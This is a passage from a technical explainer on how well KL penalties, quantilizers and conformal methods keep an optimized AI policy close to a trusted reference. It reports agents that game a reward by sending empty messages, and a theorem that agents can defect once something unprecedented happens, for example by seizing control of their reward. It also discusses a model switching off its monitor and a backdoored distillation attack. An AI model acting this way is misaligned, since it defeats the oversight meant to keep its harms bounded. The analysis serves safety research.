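A developer might hope to solve this with a better copy. The paper's main theorem is about an ideal copy, a Bayesian imitator with unlimited computing power. The imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. It then gives more weight to programs that predict the behaviour well, and mixes their predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

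Suppose the imitator has watched an engineer tidy storage carefully for years. One hypothesis is that the engineer is always careful. Another is that the engineer is careful until the company's first merger, then does whatever saves the most money. If the company has never merged, both hypotheses have predicted every action equally well. The second has less weight because it is more complicated, but the imitator has no evidence against it.

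The proof makes this precise for any event E that has never happened before:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a near-maximal proxy score and follows it.
2. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute the score and run the search. If this code takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original program's weight.
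3. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, and all of them predict the high-scoring policy.

The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. A new policy can switch to the high-scoring policy for the rest of its lifetime and add at most Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69Δ, nats of KL divergence from the imitator. This bound does not depend on the demonstrator's actual character. It holds even if the demonstrator would never behave this way after E, since the imitator has no way to learn that.

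The new policy can also wait before deviating from the reference. KL divergence adds up over time, so the policy can accumulate none by imitating the reference until something unprecedented happens, then use its whole KL budget at once.

If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the switch uses at most 693 nats. That is far above a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, but an agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 69,000 tokens, or seven of the 10,000-token plans discussed earlier. If the developer uses a penalty instead of a budget, the agent incurs the penalty once and collects the extra reward for as long as it runs.

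This is dangerous only if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume they are, and have in mind an agent that could permanently get the highest possible reward only by taking control of how people reward it. They also assume the agent is clever enough to find a way to do this. A developer who doubts either assumption has less reason to worry about the theorem, but the triangle inequality fails either way.

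Ratio caps handle this problem better than KL budgets, although the paper doesn't make the comparison. In the 1,000-bit example, the theorem guarantees the high-scoring policy only a 2^(−1000) share of the imitator's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies that share by at most 100, which leaves it negligible. But the guaranteed share is only a lower limit, and a real copy might give a dangerous plan far more probability, as the copy of the engineer did.

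Switching to total variation distance, another common measure, would make matters worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer limits this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the imperfect score. This happens even when the reference is a perfect copy.

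### Why more examples help so slowly

More examples make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations. But they affect the theorem's limit only because an event then has to be more complicated to count as unprecedented, and so takes more code to recognize.

This complexity grows very slowly. The simplest example of an unprecedented event is reaching a particular time step for the first time. After 100,000 steps, an agent has yet to reach step one million, and after 100 billion steps it has yet to reach step one trillion. One trillion is a million times larger than one million, but it takes hardly any more code to write a one followed by twelve zeros than a one followed by six. There is always a short description of some number that the agent hasn't reached yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable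 function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on.

An agent with a short lifetime may never reach step one trillion, so this proof gives little indication of how soon a convenient event will occur. As evidence on timing, the paper cites experience with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets. Deployed agents probably encounter new situations at least as often, since people keep giving them new tools.

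### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A smaller model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

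With the usual fixed penalty, the agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or faced a penalty so high that it learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned little reward.

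The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher sends an empty message, the student tends to send one back, which the scoring model rates as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Empty messages also use few tokens, so the agent can fit many of these rewards into one conversation. Agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early to establish the pattern, and continuing it then took few additional nats. They also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. Agents with 10 nats used almost all of their budget on the same strategy but succeeded less often.

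The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average KL divergence per token, but it didn't make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation came after the switch. This supports the researchers' advice to count the divergence over a whole episode.

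Cohen and colleagues are making an informed guess when they link this result to the copying gap. A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 times has a divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training text has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the copy but further than that from the conversations the copy was trained on, though nobody measured the second distance. Training text may also contain broken or incomplete transcripts, in which silence is more common than in real lessons.

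The experiment has other limits, acknowledged in the paper. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and both the model and the training process were too weak to show the failure in the theorem. The experiment produced a silent teacher, which is bad but not catastrophic. The theorem's dangerous policy is simple because a short program can search for the highest score, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Still, the experiment shows that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple and unusual pattern with a small KL divergence.

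Johnston, in an online comment on the paper, compares this to adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a classifier gets them wrong. In both cases, a search finds a large error within a small allowed distance. Johnston suggests also checking whether a summary of the text looks normal, since a strange conversation may have a strange summary even if each token looks ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested this on the silent teacher. A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model could reason its way to blatant reward hacking in well-written paragraphs.

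Learned copies don't always have the ideal imitator's caution about unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to copy experts in simulated robot tasks. The uncertainty in the networks' predictions fell away from the experts' examples, when it should have risen. The KL penalty then pushed the new policy strongly towards bad predictions, which made learning slow and unstable. Copies that stayed uncertain in unfamiliar situations worked much better.

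An overconfident copy rules out too much, which is the opposite of the fault in the theorem. But this offers no protection if the copy is confident about a harmful action. Unlike these robot controllers, language models normally give every possible next token some probability, so they don't rule anything out completely.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ideal imitator with a more pessimistic one from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

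For example, an imitator might have three plausible hypotheses about an engineer whose disk is full:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Compress files | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Delete backups | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 15% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give deletion a small probability, which an optimizer could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, because under at least one plausible hypothesis the engineer would never do it. The paper describes this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true description of the engineer is in the set, the imitator can't give any action more probability than the engineer does. A new policy's KL divergence from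 the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the engineer, so a KL budget measured against the imitator also holds against the engineer.

The same reasoning extends to quantilizers, although the paper doesn't say so. If ν(a) is the pessimistic imitator's probability for action a, a ratio cap gives

Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ τ(a)/q,

so the quantilizer causes at most 1/q times the engineer's own expected harm. The quantilizer has to be free to ask for help as well, because the actions that the imitator allows may not provide enough probability to choose from.

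The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, though it may never stop asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, which included about 12,000 recommendations, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

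The guarantee depends on the demonstrator's true behaviour being one of the imitator's hypotheses. The travel agent's was among the half million, but a real person's is unlikely to be. Someone also has to decide how implausible a hypothesis must be before the imitator ignores it, which requires estimating how much weight the true hypothesis had at the start. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee for rare disasters is weak. An event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, but the proven limit on its probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator.

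The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. A developer could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important hypotheses. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people. That may be a serious drawback for some tasks, such as finding a cure for malaria, which people could recognize even if finding it took steps that none of them would have taken.

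Later work explores similar ideas but does not close this gap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The method needs a measure of how similar two situations are, which is hard to define for open-ended work with language. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites the paper that introduced the silent teacher, but no one seems to have published an attempt to repeat that paper's experiment on a newer model.

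*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) comes closest to something a developer could run today. Its algorithm draws an output from one of several models at random, and is more likely to accept it if even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are fairly high. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The developer chooses a number s, and the algorithm's chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. R therefore limits the increase in risk, as 1/q does for a quantilizer.

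In a small test, one of three image generators hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a generator at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm returned no such pictures for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and never abstained with R = 4.

A developer could use several long-deployed models as the inputs, so that the result would not depend on any one model's record. But two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm then almost always abstains. The algorithm therefore suits short or tightly specified answers better than long plans. Models from one company may also share flaws, and Kalai and colleagues warn that some jailbreaks already work on many models.

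### SFT policies, deployed models and distilled copies

The argument applies most directly to SFT policies. The paper itself makes this connection, treating a language model's reference policy as a prediction of what trusted people would do. Its statement that all leading models are KL-regularized to such a policy is now too broad, since some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, likewise teaches that training on checkable rewards has different best practices from training on human preferences. But developers who do use an SFT policy as the reference have to estimate how often that policy itself causes harm, even if they carefully select the people who write its examples.

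The SFT policy may be quite safe if nobody optimizes it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a one-in-a-billion chance will almost never carry it out. The danger comes from an optimizer that looks for such plans because they score well.

The paper does not discuss deployed models that serve as their own reference, so the rest of this argument is an inference from it. If a developer keeps a deployed model unchanged, the reference is the same policy that produced the record, so there is no copying gap. The rule-of-three calculations then apply directly, with the adjustments for unnoticed failures and changed conditions.

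However, the record sets no limit on harm in new situations, and an optimizer can amplify the model's small probabilities there. Suppose a new tool lets a model switch off its own monitor, and the model would do so once in 10,000 tasks. A KL budget of 10 nats would let the new policy switch it off every time, since ln 10,000 is about 9.2. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so in up to 1% of tasks. The theorem shows that an ideal imitator must have small probabilities of this kind. It doesn't prove the same of a deployed model that has also gone through reinforcement learning, but a clean record doesn't rule out such probabilities.

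A developer can test for harmful plans by inventing a new situation, writing out a harmful plan and calculating how likely the model is to produce it. This works even for a plan that would appear only once in a billion samples. But the calculation covers only the written-out version, and the same plan can have a vast number of other wordings whose probabilities add up. The developer can also check only the plans they think of.

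The copying gap returns if the reference is a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs. Developers distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and might want to do this with an old reference policy because a quantilizer needs so many samples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual training objective spreads the student's probability more broadly than the teacher's and makes previously unlikely answers more likely. If an old model deletes backups once in 100 million tasks, a student that does so once in 1,000 can still be within about 0.001 nats of it by the measure used in training. The old model's record would then understate the student's rate of deleting backups by a factor of 100,000.

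Ordinary safety tests may not reveal how a learned copy differs from the trusted policy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher had a backdoor and some of the training prompts contained its trigger. The student learned to cause harm when the trigger was present and became better at refusing harmful requests when it was absent. A student can therefore look safer on a standard test but be more dangerous in situations the test leaves out. Because the attack was deliberate, it is not evidence that ordinary distillation creates backdoors.

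When the original is a model, the developer can sample plans from the student and calculate how likely the original is to produce each one. This shows how much more likely the student is than the original to produce a given plan, which is the gap that matters for safety. The developer could then refuse any plan that the student makes more than twice as likely as the original does. If this removes only a few plans, a quantilizer that chooses among the rest can cause at most about 2/q times the original's harm. The developer has to keep the original model and run it on every plan, but the student, which takes less compute to run, can write the proposals, and the harm bound is still relative to the model with the track record.

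## Can an old policy's data set how far a new policy may depart from it?

A developer who chooses a quantilizer's q by hand must first estimate how often the reference policy fails. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, combines the two steps. The developer states how much harm is tolerable, and an algorithm uses the old policy's log to calculate how far a new policy can depart from the old one without exceeding that limit. Conformal methods are statistical methods whose guarantees hold for a limited number of observations and don't depend on a particular model of the data.

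The procedure works on policies that are already trained, so a developer can apply it to someone else's model if the model's probabilities are available. The developer can also change the tolerance later without retraining.

### From a log to a ratio cap

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the old policy, and record each action and its loss, a number between 0 (no harm) and some maximum B.
2. Set part of the log aside for calibration, and use the rest to train a new policy by any method.
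3. Choose a tolerance α, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. Test a series of policies that lie between the old one and the new one, from the most cautious to the boldest. Stop at the first whose estimated loss exceeds α, and keep the one before it.
5. Run the chosen policy by rejection sampling, which means drawing actions and discarding some of them at random.

The policies in step 4 come from clipping. If π₀ is the old policy, π the new one and b the clipping level, the policy in between is

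π_b(a) = min(π(a), b · π₀(a)) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. At a very low b this is the old policy, and at a high enough b it is the new one. No action becomes more than b/Z times as likely as under the old policy, so the ratio cap is b/Z rather than b itself.

To estimate the loss of a policy that has never run, the algorithm reweights the log. If the new policy deletes files three times as often as the old one did, each logged deletion should count three times:

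E_π[loss] = E_π₀[(π(a)/π₀(a)) · loss].

The log records what happened after each logged action, so the developer doesn't need to predict it. Switching policies changes only how often the agent takes each action, and the two policies' probabilities give that change exactly. For a clipped policy, the weight of a logged action is min(π(a)/π₀(a), b)/Z.

Rejection sampling then enforces the cap. The developer draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, b · π₀(a)/π(a)), and draws again after a rejection. This takes 1/Z draws on average. Drawing from the old policy instead takes b/Z draws, which is fewer when b is below one. With the old policy, the average number of draws equals the ratio cap, just as a quantilizer needs about 1/q samples.

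### Why the best-looking policy is a bad choice

Suppose a developer will accept harm in 5% of tasks and has 20 candidate policies, each of which causes harm in 10%. The developer estimates each candidate's rate from a separate sample of 100 cases. Any one candidate has about a 6% chance of looking acceptable by luck, but the chance that at least one will is about 70%. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, because choosing the option with the best estimate tends to mean choosing one whose estimate is too good. A developer has the same problem when estimating the loss at many clipping levels and then choosing, from those that pass, the level that allows the largest departure from the old policy.

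Prinster and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They add an imaginary next case to the log and give it the maximum loss B and the largest weight any action could have. They also test the clipping levels in increasing order and stop at the first one that fails. If the estimates at successive levels were 18%, 25%, 31% and 28%, a developer with a tolerance of 30% would keep the level with 25%, even though the level with 28% also passes.

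The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who knows the next case. If that developer chose the clipping level using both the log and the next case, the weighted average loss over all these cases would be at most α. The real developer doesn't know the next case and assumes the worst about it, so the real choice is at least as cautious.

This is not quite enough, because the chosen level depends on which case happens to come last. For a closely related procedure, Prinster and colleagues construct a three-case example in which the average loss is 50% above the tolerance despite both precautions. Their guarantee therefore has an extra term:

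average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen clipping level changes, in relative terms, when one case in the data replaces another. Clipping helps here, since doubling b changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two. A small change in the level can't cause a large change in behaviour.

### A log of ten actions

Suppose that an agent tidies cloud storage, and the recorded loss is 1 if a user later asks for a file back and 0 otherwise. The old policy's calibration log has ten actions:

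| Action | Old policy | New policy | Ratio | Times logged | Files asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Compress files | 30% | 30% | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete duplicates | 20% | 60% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Because there are so few cases, the developer sets a loose tolerance of 30%. At b = 1, each logged archiving of a file has weight 0.2 and every other logged action has weight 1, so the weights total 6. (Z affects all the weights equally, so it cancels.) One deletion led to a loss, so the plain estimate is 1/6. The imaginary next case adds 1 to both the losses and the total, which raises the estimate to 2/7.

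| Clipping level b | Ratio cap b/Z | Plain estimate | Estimate with the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 21.4% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 30.0% | 46.2% |

The search stops at 1.5 and keeps b = 1. To run this policy, the developer draws actions from the new policy, always accepts archiving or compressing, and accepts a deletion one time in three. Deletions then make up a third of the agent's actions, compared with a fifth under the old policy and three fifths under the new one.

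The plain estimate, based on two logged deletions, would have allowed the new policy unchanged. If deletions actually lead to a request 70% of the time, the new policy would cause a request in 42% of tasks and the clipped policy in about 23%.

### Experiments with common failures

The first experiment tests the related procedure, which sets a filter's threshold instead of a ratio cap, on false claims in medical answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered nearly 5,000 medical questions from four collections, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each claim with a reference answer. The filter removes claims in which the model has low confidence, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

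A stricter filter can raise this loss. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from 25% to 33%. Earlier conformal methods assume that a stricter setting never raises the loss. The new procedure doesn't need that assumption, and it kept the false share within the target at all 20 tolerances tested, from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative replaces the loss with a more pessimistic version that never rises as the filter gets stricter. The other, Learn Then Test, requires high confidence at each threshold.

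The other two experiments in the main paper test the ratio cap. In one, a learning system chooses which records to study next, using data on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The old policy samples typical records, and the new one favors records the system is uncertain about. Unusual records are more likely to break an artificial safety rule. The system starts with 48 records, a fifth of them for calibration, so its first log is about as long as the one in the storage example. With a tolerance of 20%, the system kept violations at the target while its prediction error fell. In some cases its error was lower than without the cap.

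The third experiment imitates the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 tokens, and an artificial scoring function rewards certain patterns and rejects sequences that contain forbidden pairs. The old policy learned from a search that produced about 100,000 scored sequences. Prinster and colleagues then trained the model on its own results for 20 rounds. Without a cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon contained forbidden pairs. The cap kept violations under control, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without the cap.

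Another test compares the method with a standard optimizer that tries to learn the safety rule on its own. At three settings, the optimizer broke the rule more often than the 40% tolerance allowed. With the cap, the violation rate stayed below 40% and the reward was similar or better.

These results support the claim that a log can be used to set the cap when failures are common and someone records them. They are weaker evidence that the cap does not reduce performance. A forbidden sequence has no value in the design task, and records that break the rule have noisier measurements in the learning task, so avoiding violations also saves effort. But in the cloud-computing example, deleting the backups gets the best proxy score, so a cap that prevents it must lower that score.

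### How the cap compares with a quantilizer's

The ratio cap b/Z limits the expected hidden cost to b/Z times the old policy's, just as 1/q does for a quantilizer. The cap of 1.67 in the storage example corresponds to q = 0.6. Unlike a quantilizer, which discards every action below its cutoff, clipping keeps the new policy's relative probabilities wherever they fit under the cap.

Quantilizers and Conformal Policy Control also differ in how the cap is set. A quantilizer's developer chooses q, and the guarantee limits the average of every kind of hidden harm, recorded or not, to a multiple of the old policy's average. Conformal Policy Control calculates the cap from observed losses only. Its guarantee is more useful for those losses, because it limits their average directly rather than to a multiple of an unknown rate. But for any other harm, the developer has only the ratio cap, which may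 be large.

The method also uses as much of the developer's harm tolerance as it can. If the old policy causes harm in 0.1% of tasks and the developer tolerates 1%, the method selects a policy whose harm rate is as close to 1% as the log allows. The new policy may then cause harm ten times as often as the old one, so the method doesn't guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe.

### Disasters that have never happened

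For a disaster that has never occurred, every recorded loss is zero. The only loss in the estimate then belongs to the imaginary next case. If the loss is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and C is the ratio cap, that case contributes about C/(n + C) after n logged cases, provided that some action reaches the cap. This is within the tolerance when

C ≤ nα/(1 − α),

which for a small tolerance is about nα. The largest caps that a clean log can support are therefore:

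| Clean logged cases | Tolerance of 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | None | None |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | None |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 300 million | 3 million | 30,000 | 300 |

If no clipping level passes the test, even the old policy fails it, and the method falls back on the old policy. At a cap of one, the imaginary case contributes 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of logged cases, so the tolerance can't be smaller than that. The minimum is about 9% with ten logged cases, and a tolerance of one in a million requires 999,999.

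These numbers are close to the rule of three's. With 300 million clean uses and a tolerance of one in a million, that rule allows a cap of 100, and Conformal Policy Control allows 300. The caps differ by a factor of three because the rule of three requires 95% confidence, whereas the new method's guarantee is about an average. The new method therefore hardly shortens the clean record a developer needs when the disaster has never happened. Reweighting helps when the log contains both harmful and harmless actions. A log without losses contains no evidence about which actions are dangerous, so the cap comes entirely from the assumption about the next case.

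A clean log can also produce a worryingly large cap. Suppose an agent's log covers 10,000 cases and records only whether users complained, and none did. With a tolerance of 1%, the cap can reach about 100. If the old policy occasionally leaked passwords and nobody recorded it, the new policy could leak them 100 times as often. A developer can prevent this by setting a fixed upper limit on the cap, but has to choose that limit by hand.

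One recorded disaster at most roughly halves the cap, because it adds no more weight to the losses than the imaginary case does. In conservative Bayesian inference, one death raised the required mileage about twentyfold. The effect on the cap is much smaller because a single disaster changes an average over a long log only slightly.

For very small tolerances, the extra term in the guarantee can be larger than the tolerance. If replacing one case changed the clipping level by 1% on average, the proven limit would be about 1%, which is ten thousand times a tolerance of one in a million. A long log may well make the level far more stable than that, but the developer would have to show it. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the experiments used approximations.

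Measuring losses in money raises a similar difficulty, because the minimum tolerance grows with the maximum loss. If the worst outcome costs $100,000 and the log has 10,000 cases, the developer can't set a tolerance below about $10 per task. If the loss has no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

### What the developer has to assume

The method assumes that the old policy's true average loss is within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues consider this a weak assumption, since any existing policy qualifies if the tolerance is loose enough. The search partly checks this assumption, because the most cautious level it tests is practically the old policy. But when the log is short, an old policy whose true average loss is somewhat above the tolerance can easily pass this check, so the developer still needs some other reason to trust it.

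The environment must also stay the same. The algorithm corrects for changes in the agent's behavior, but not for changes in the requests the agent gets or in the effects of its actions. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

Someone has to observe each loss and connect it to the action that caused it. Losses that go unnoticed or surface late make this log less reliable, as they do any deployment record. Reweighting can add to the error if the new policy favours actions whose harm is hard to notice, because the log makes those actions look safe.

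The guarantee is an average over situations and over the logs that a developer might have collected. A tolerance of 5% allows harm in half the tasks of one user in ten, provided other users are unharmed. It also allows an unlucky log to produce a much worse policy than usual. Prinster and colleagues argue that an average is suitable for deciding whether to deploy a system to a whole population, but is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case.

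Long agent tasks pose a practical problem because small changes in probability multiply across steps. If a new policy makes each of 100 successive steps 10% more likely, it makes the complete plan nearly 14,000 times as likely. With a clipping level of 100, rejection sampling would discard more than 99% of such plans. The experiments with a ratio cap involved single choices and sequences of 32 tokens, so they offer little guidance on plans of 10,000 tokens.

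### Earlier methods for improving on a known policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses an old policy's data to improve on it safely. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and a confidence level, and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that performs worse than that minimum. The guarantee weakens over repeated rounds of improvement. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit on the probability of an error in k rounds from twice the error probability of a single round to k times it. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore have up to a 50% chance of an error.

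High-confidence methods either certify a policy or return none. Conformal Policy Control can also take an unsafe policy that someone else trained and make it safe enough to use by rejecting some of its actions, but its safety guarantee holds on average rather than with high confidence.

The high-confidence methods also rely on reweighting, and the amount of data they need grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids this by counting how often the old policy tried each action in each situation. Where the count is too low, the algorithm copies the old policy's probability for that action. Suppose the storage agent's log has plenty of archiving and compressing but few deletions. The algorithm keeps deletions at the old policy's 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of the remaining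 actions looks better.

This amounts to a separate cap for each action on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The cap is 1 for actions with little data, and actions with plenty of data have no cap. This is an attractive way to treat rare disasters in mild optimization. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 may raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting backups to one in 200, but this algorithm would leave it unchanged in any given situation. The agent might still reach dangerous situations more often than before, and harms that the reward omits could increase without a cap if they came from actions with plenty of data.

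Laroche and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares and on randomly generated problems, repeating each test 100,000 times with new data. It beat existing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that can also reduce the probability of rarely tried actions did even better in most tests, although it has no safety guarantee.

The theory requires far more data than the experiments used. For the grid, suppose that the largest possible return is 1, the user accepts a shortfall of 0.1, and the required confidence is 95%. The paper's sufficient condition for letting the learner optimize freely is then about eight million observations of every move in every square. Laroche and colleagues instead treat the minimum count as a setting to tune. The method also needs situations to recur so that it can count them, but a language-model agent's transcript almost never occurs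 twice.

Later versions relax some of these requirements. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the minimum count with a gradual limit, so that the new policy can change more where the data are more certain. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) address cases where the old policy's probabilities are unknown, as when the data come from people. They estimate the policy from its logged actions and prove that a guarantee relative to the true policy still holds, with little loss of performance in their tests. That guarantee covers average performance, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters when a learned copy replaces the people it imitates. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still defines success as, with high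 probability, performing at least as well as the old policy, less a small permitted loss.

The stricter aim of *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) is that the agent should never visit an unsafe state, even during training. A safe policy collects the data. It need not perform well, but it must vary its actions enough to explore. The algorithm uses these data to learn Q(a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in the current situation. The new policy is the KL-regularized solution described earlier, with Q(a) in place of the proxy score and λ as the weight of the penalty.

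They tested the method on two standard toy problems: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. On the lake, the new policy outperformed the safe policy that had collected its data. With the pole, it usually matched or outperformed up to six standard methods, and it kept the pole more upright than most of them at the same score. But the method became overcautious and scored poorly when it had to learn the safe policy from a dataset and choose from a continuous range of forces.

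In both problems, the safe behavior was engineered rather than established by a deployment record. A hand-written rule kept the first agent away from the holes, and a conventional controller balanced the pole. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data may still enter unsafe states. When they compute the penalty, they also give every action a small probability in the reference, which keeps the KL divergence finite but lets the new policy take actions that the safe policy never would. The data don't determine λ either, so the developer has to choose by hand how far the new policy may depart from the old one.

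## What happens to the guarantee when each model becomes the reference for the next?

The guarantees so far cover a single step, from a reference policy to a policy optimized against it. A developer who releases a new model every few months will probably want to repeat that step. Model 1 is a more useful starting point for model 2 than model 0 is, because it already succeeds at more tasks. The developer then has a moving reference, a reference policy periodically replaced by a newer one. Model 0, the only policy anyone had independent reason to trust, plays no direct part in training model 2 or any later model.

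### Ratio caps multiply

Suppose that each model is a quantilizer built on the previous one, always with the same q. If π_k(a) is the probability that model k takes action a, each step guarantees that π_k(a) is at most π_{k−1}(a)/q. After k steps,

π_k(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q^k,

and the expected hidden cost can grow by the same factor. If model 0 causes a disaster at most once in 100 million tasks and q is 0.1, the limit is one in 10 million for model 1 and one in 1,000 for model 5. To hold model 5 to one in a million, the developer would need a model 0 that causes the disaster at most once in 100 billion tasks. By the rule of three, that takes 300 billion clean uses. These figures assume that nobody learns anything new about the later models along the way.

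When every generation uses the same proxy, the chain is equivalent to one much stronger quantilizer, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the corresponding fact that taking the best of N outputs from a policy that already returns the best of N is the same as taking the best of N² from the original policy. Twenty rounds of best-of-two are therefore the same as taking the best of about a million outputs from the original policy.

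However, the chain costs much less than selecting one plan in 100,000 directly from model 0, which takes about 100,000 samples, or $40,000 per plan at the earlier price. If the developer trains each model to imitate the quantilizer's choices before starting the next round, each round needs only about ten samples per training example. Sessa and colleagues designed their method around this saving. But the cost of sampling also discouraged developers from using a very small q, and a chain removes that obstacle. Each round of imitation can also introduce a new copying gap.

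If the proxy changes between generations, the cap of 1/q^k still holds, but an action can reach that cap only if it scores near the top on each generation's proxy.

### KL limits chain far worse

A KL limit gives weak protection against rare disasters even in one generation, and in a chain it soon gives none. The table compares a KL limit of 2 nats with a ratio cap of e² (about 7.4), each applied per generation, for a disaster that model 0 causes once in a billion tasks.

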